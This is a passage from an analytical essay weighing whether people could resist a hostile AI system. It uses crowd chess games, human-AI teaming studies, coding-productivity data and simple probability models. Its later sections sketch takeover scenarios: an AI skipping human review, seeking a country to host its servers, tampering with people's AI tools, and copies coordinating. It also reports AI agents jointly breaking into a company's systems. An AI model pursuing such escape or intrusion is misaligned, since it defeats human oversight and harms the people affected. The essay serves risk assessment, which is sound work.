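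| Member of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyer or judge | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctor | +1.2 | 640,000 |

In the table, heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but have lower intelligence scores. However, the larger the company, the higher its chief executive's score. That could be because intelligence helps people run companies, or because larger companies can hire people who are better in every way.

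A simple calculation shows how much it could matter that boards also look for other qualities. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on 16 unrelated qualities, one of which is the ability that the army tests. Suppose also that large companies find people who are 3.4 standard deviations above average overall, or about one person in 3,000. Their average score on any single quality would then be

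3.4 / √16 = 0.85

which is the figure in the table. Now imagine a candidate who matches these people in the other 15 qualities but is 5 standard deviations above average on the army's test. The candidate's overall score would be

3.4 + (5 − 0.85) / √16 ≈ 4.4

Only about one person in 220,000 would be that good. Any board would want to hire such a candidate but would be unlikely to find one, because only one person in 3.5 million scores that high on the test alone. So leaders could have modest scores even if much higher ability would be very useful to them. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would already have hired cleverer ones if it were worthwhile. But that assumes cleverer candidates with the other 15 qualities are available.

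The calculation assumes that each extra standard deviation of ability helps as much as the last, which Barak and Edelman doubt. The Swedish data can't settle this, because hardly any of the men were that far above average. But the data do suggest that an AI system would need many other qualities to lead people well, and some of them, such as a reputation built over decades, may be hard to acquire quickly.

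### The World against one grandmaster

A 1999 chess game tested whether a crowd could compete with one superior player. Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each of their moves. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, kept a shared record of everyone's analysis so that people could build on each other's ideas instead of repeating them. The crowd followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

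Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. Later computer analysis proved that the crowd could still have drawn after its 50th move. The crowd made the losing mistake on its 54th move, which Krush had recommended. Her advice for the 58th move arrived late because of an email mix-up, and the crowd chose a weaker move than the one she wanted, but the game was already lost. Kasparov later admitted that he had read the crowd's public discussion and used it to his advantage. The teams in Moore and Berkowitz's experiment had the same problem, because they had to coordinate on a telephone line that their opponents could hear.

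In 2025, a crowd did better against Magnus Carlsen. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the game lasted six weeks and ended in a draw after 32 moves. The crowd nearly lost a piece for nothing on the fifth move, when 35% of the voters chose a blunder that fell only 700 votes short. The crowd had five coaches and gradually became better organised. Its members began looking for tempting blunders in advance and asking how Carlsen could win if they avoided major mistakes.

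Crowds don't usually do this well. In *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Paul mentions that a crowd drew with Carlsen in 2002, when he was 11, but that crowds lost to him in 2014 and to Viswanathan Anand in 2024, when about 70,000 people took part.

Voting helps only if most voters tend to be right. Suppose 101 people vote between a good move and a bad one, and each has an independent 55% chance of choosing the good one. The majority will choose it 84% of the time, just as a player who wins 55% of rounds wins 84% of best-of-101 matches. But if the bad move is a trap that each voter has only a 45% chance of avoiding, the majority will avoid it just 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. Krush's shared analysis and the discussion among Carlsen's opponents helped because they could change people's minds before the vote.

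The two games suggest that a well-organised crowd can play at about the level of the best individual, but not far above it. Stockfish is rated more than 800 points above the human record, so a crowd that struggles to draw with Carlsen would probably lose to it. The crowds also needed about a day for each move, and they would lose much of the benefit of discussion if an AI system could force them to decide in minutes.

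### Do people still add anything to a stronger machine?

People can also use AI themselves. In the late 1990s, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a program. According to Barak and Edelman, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone during the 1990s and 2000s. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human partner decided which program to trust when two disagreed, and usually didn't contribute better moves. Later the programs became so strong that having a human decide no longer made sense, and now a program can make that choice too. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared.

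People still use chess programs in correspondence chess, where they can spend days on a move. 200 Open Games (2023), a chess blog, counts only one real win in a tournament it describes. The winner came first largely because an opponent had given him a knight for nothing. The blogger thinks the chess program Stockfish can defend any sound position, so a human partner makes little or no difference. A former highly ranked player disagrees in the LessWrong forum discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*. In his experience, people help by finding mistakes in opening books and by comparing several programs whose weaknesses they know, though this takes a lot of time. It is hard to tell who is right because almost every game is a draw.

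*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, so the average result with AI would beat about 74% of the results without it. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

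The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI system, working together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
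| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI system and when to overrule it than people who are bad at the task. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations they studied, the person had the final say. Showing people the AI system's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference. The combinations did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing between fixed options, but their gain on creative tasks over the better partner alone could have been due to chance.

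These experiments used AI systems from before mid-2023. If newer systems are better than people at more tasks, a human partner should make the result worse in more tasks. People facing a hostile AI system may therefore do slightly worse than it if they keep the final say, even when their own AI tool is just as good. They may keep up if they let the tool decide, but then they depend on it to act in their interests.

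People may lose little accuracy by keeping the final say, though. In the test with hotel reviews, the AI system was 18 percentage points more accurate than people alone, and people working with it were 14 points more accurate. An opponent with the remaining four-point lead could turn it into a decisive advantage only in a contest with many rounds, or one in which small mistakes are fatal.

### Seventeen times as much code

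Even if AI tools make people much faster at one kind of work, the final result may not improve nearly as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers between 2022 and 2026. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools included programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. These are the estimated effects of using all three:

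| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to human bottlenecks. An agent can write thousands of lines overnight, but somebody still has to review them and decide whether the product is ready. The estimates fit a model in which work from one stage and human effort at the next are poor substitutes for each other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, one stage of the model is

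output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage and H is the human effort available to deal with it. Both equal 1 before AI arrives. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even a millionfold increase adds almost nothing more.

The last bottleneck is other people's attention. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had risen overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to find them.

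Other studies of coding tools disagree even about whether the tools make individual developers more productive. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), in which agents lowered experienced developers' productivity by 19%, and other studies that found gains of 35–40%.

These results are good evidence against assuming that progress speeds up as much as thinking does. But they describe companies in which people review the AI's work. A hostile AI system wouldn't wait for anyone's approval, so it could skip the review that slows its opponents. It would still have to find its own mistakes and get people's cooperation for anything it couldn't do itself.

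Another bottleneck is that people ignore good advice. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that governments pursue many policies that no expert really supports, so adding an accurate AI forecaster to the critics may change little. He gives himself as an example. Two AI forecasters gave chances of only 1% and 2.2% that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. His movement had put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside the forecasters' expertise and kept hoping.

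Alexander may be right, since forecasters have a poor record on the future of AI. But a society whose members all find reasons to reject unwelcome forecasts will get little benefit from better ones. This stubbornness would also hinder a hostile AI system that tried to gain influence by giving good advice.

### Could AI systems cooperate better than people?

If power comes from cooperation, AI systems might gain power by cooperating with each other. Copies of one model start with the same skills, so they don't need to spend years teaching each other, and they can read each other's writing in seconds. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported that many AI agents had worked together to break into a company's systems.

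Suppose that, in Henrich's model, AI copies are as inventive as his Geniuses and have as many friends as his Butterflies, and that each generation tries to make the invention and then learns from the generation before. By the third generation, 93% of the copies would have the invention, compared with 3% of the Butterflies. The Butterflies would catch up after about four more generations, but if a new invention appeared every three generations, they would always be behind. The copies' lead could be even larger, because a generation of them might last an hour.

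Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. When they do, a vote among 101 copies is little more reliable than one copy's answer. A trick that beats one copy, such as the ring attack on KataGo, will usually beat the others. People differ more in what they know and how they think, so one trick is less likely to work on everybody.

Copies of an AI system also don't necessarily pursue the same goals. In Anthropic's marketplace, copies of Claude bargained against each other because they represented different employees. A hostile system could rely on its copies only if they kept working for it after people gave them other instructions.

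How badly people suffer from their own divisions depends on what they need to do. Suppose that a hostile AI system is looking for a country in which to keep its servers, and that each of ten countries has an independent 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

so the system will probably find a home. Now suppose that each country has only a 20% chance of discovering the system's plans, but that one warning is enough to stop it. The chance that at least one country discovers them is

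1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

When more countries are involved, keeping the system out of all of them is harder, but at least one is more likely to discover what the system is doing. So people gain most from their numbers when one success is enough, and least when everyone has to cooperate. But a warning is useful only if other countries believe it and act on it.

People's AI tools may also be unreliable. If they come from the same developer as the hostile system, they may share its faults, and the hostile system might be able to tamper with them or persuade them to help it. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. A simple program can check every step of such a proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. This would make a power station's computers much harder to break into, although an engineer could still give away the password.
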